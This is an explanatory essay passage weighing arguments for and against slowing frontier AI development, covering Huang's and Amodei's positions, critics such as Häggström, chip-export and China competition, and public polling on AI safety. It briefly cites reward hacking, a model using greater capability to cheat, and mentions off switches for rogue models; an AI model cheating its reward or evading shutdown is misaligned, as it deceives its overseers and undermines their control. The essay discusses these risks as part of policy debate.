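Early in 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia until that November, argued that constant talk of doom discourages the investment that makes AI safer. Nvidia earns more when companies train larger models, so he had an interest in this conclusion. But the argument has some support. More capable models can check their own work better, and GPT-6 Astra was both more capable than its predecessor and better at respecting its permissions. If safety comes mostly from building better models, slowing development also delays safety. Reward hacking is the main counterexample, because greater capability can also make a model better at cheating.

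Competition with China is a harder problem, because a delay that only one side observes can reduce one danger and increase another. Suppose a year's pause in America cuts the risk of an accident by three percentage points, but there is a 10% chance that China takes the lead as a result, which would raise the risk of catastrophe by 20 points. That chance adds two points of risk, so the pause reduces the total by only one. Amodei says he will not accept authoritarian states building powerful AI first, and he wants tight controls on chip exports. He thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. His plan is weakest on how much delay that lead allows, because a company can copy a published method, or a spy can steal a model, faster than a government can negotiate a treaty.

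Slowing down would also delay real benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would mean more deaths. This is a good reason to slow only the riskiest work, such as AI systems improving their successors, and leave medical uses alone.

Karpf suspects Amodei of self-interest. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for slowing everyone down. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is attractive to whichever company is ahead. His motives are a good reason not to let the companies write the limits, though they do not make him wrong about the danger. His second essay partly answers the objection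 by calling for legislation. Anthropic's own delays do not seem to have worried investors, since its shares rose about 8% on the morning he announced them.

Others think Amodei asks for far too little. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, points to his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while it urges others to be careful. The sharpest critic, the mathematician Olle Häggström, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop, and he took Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) revised that speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

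The numbers support his view that these steps are small. Over six more generations of models, 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and Lifland's group estimates that a six-week training delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Measures this small are mainly useful for testing whether a company can keep such promises and whether outsiders can check that it does.

A complete halt to the development of new models would prevent a disaster for as long as it lasted, but the danger would be the same when development resumed unless researchers had learned to foresee it better. Häggström's case is stronger if they can make that progress with existing models than if they need more capable ones.

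### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress in return for safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates regulation, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut AI systems down. That question did not mention slower progress or any other drawback, so it is weak evidence of support for a pause.

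People's reasons for worrying about AI differ from the ones in Amodei's essays. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked Americans who saw high risks from AI to explain why. The most common answer, from about a quarter of them, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. Existing chatbots could already do that. Neither a halt on new models nor an off switch for a rogue model would help these people much. They might benefit more from limits on how schools, employers and companies use existing models.
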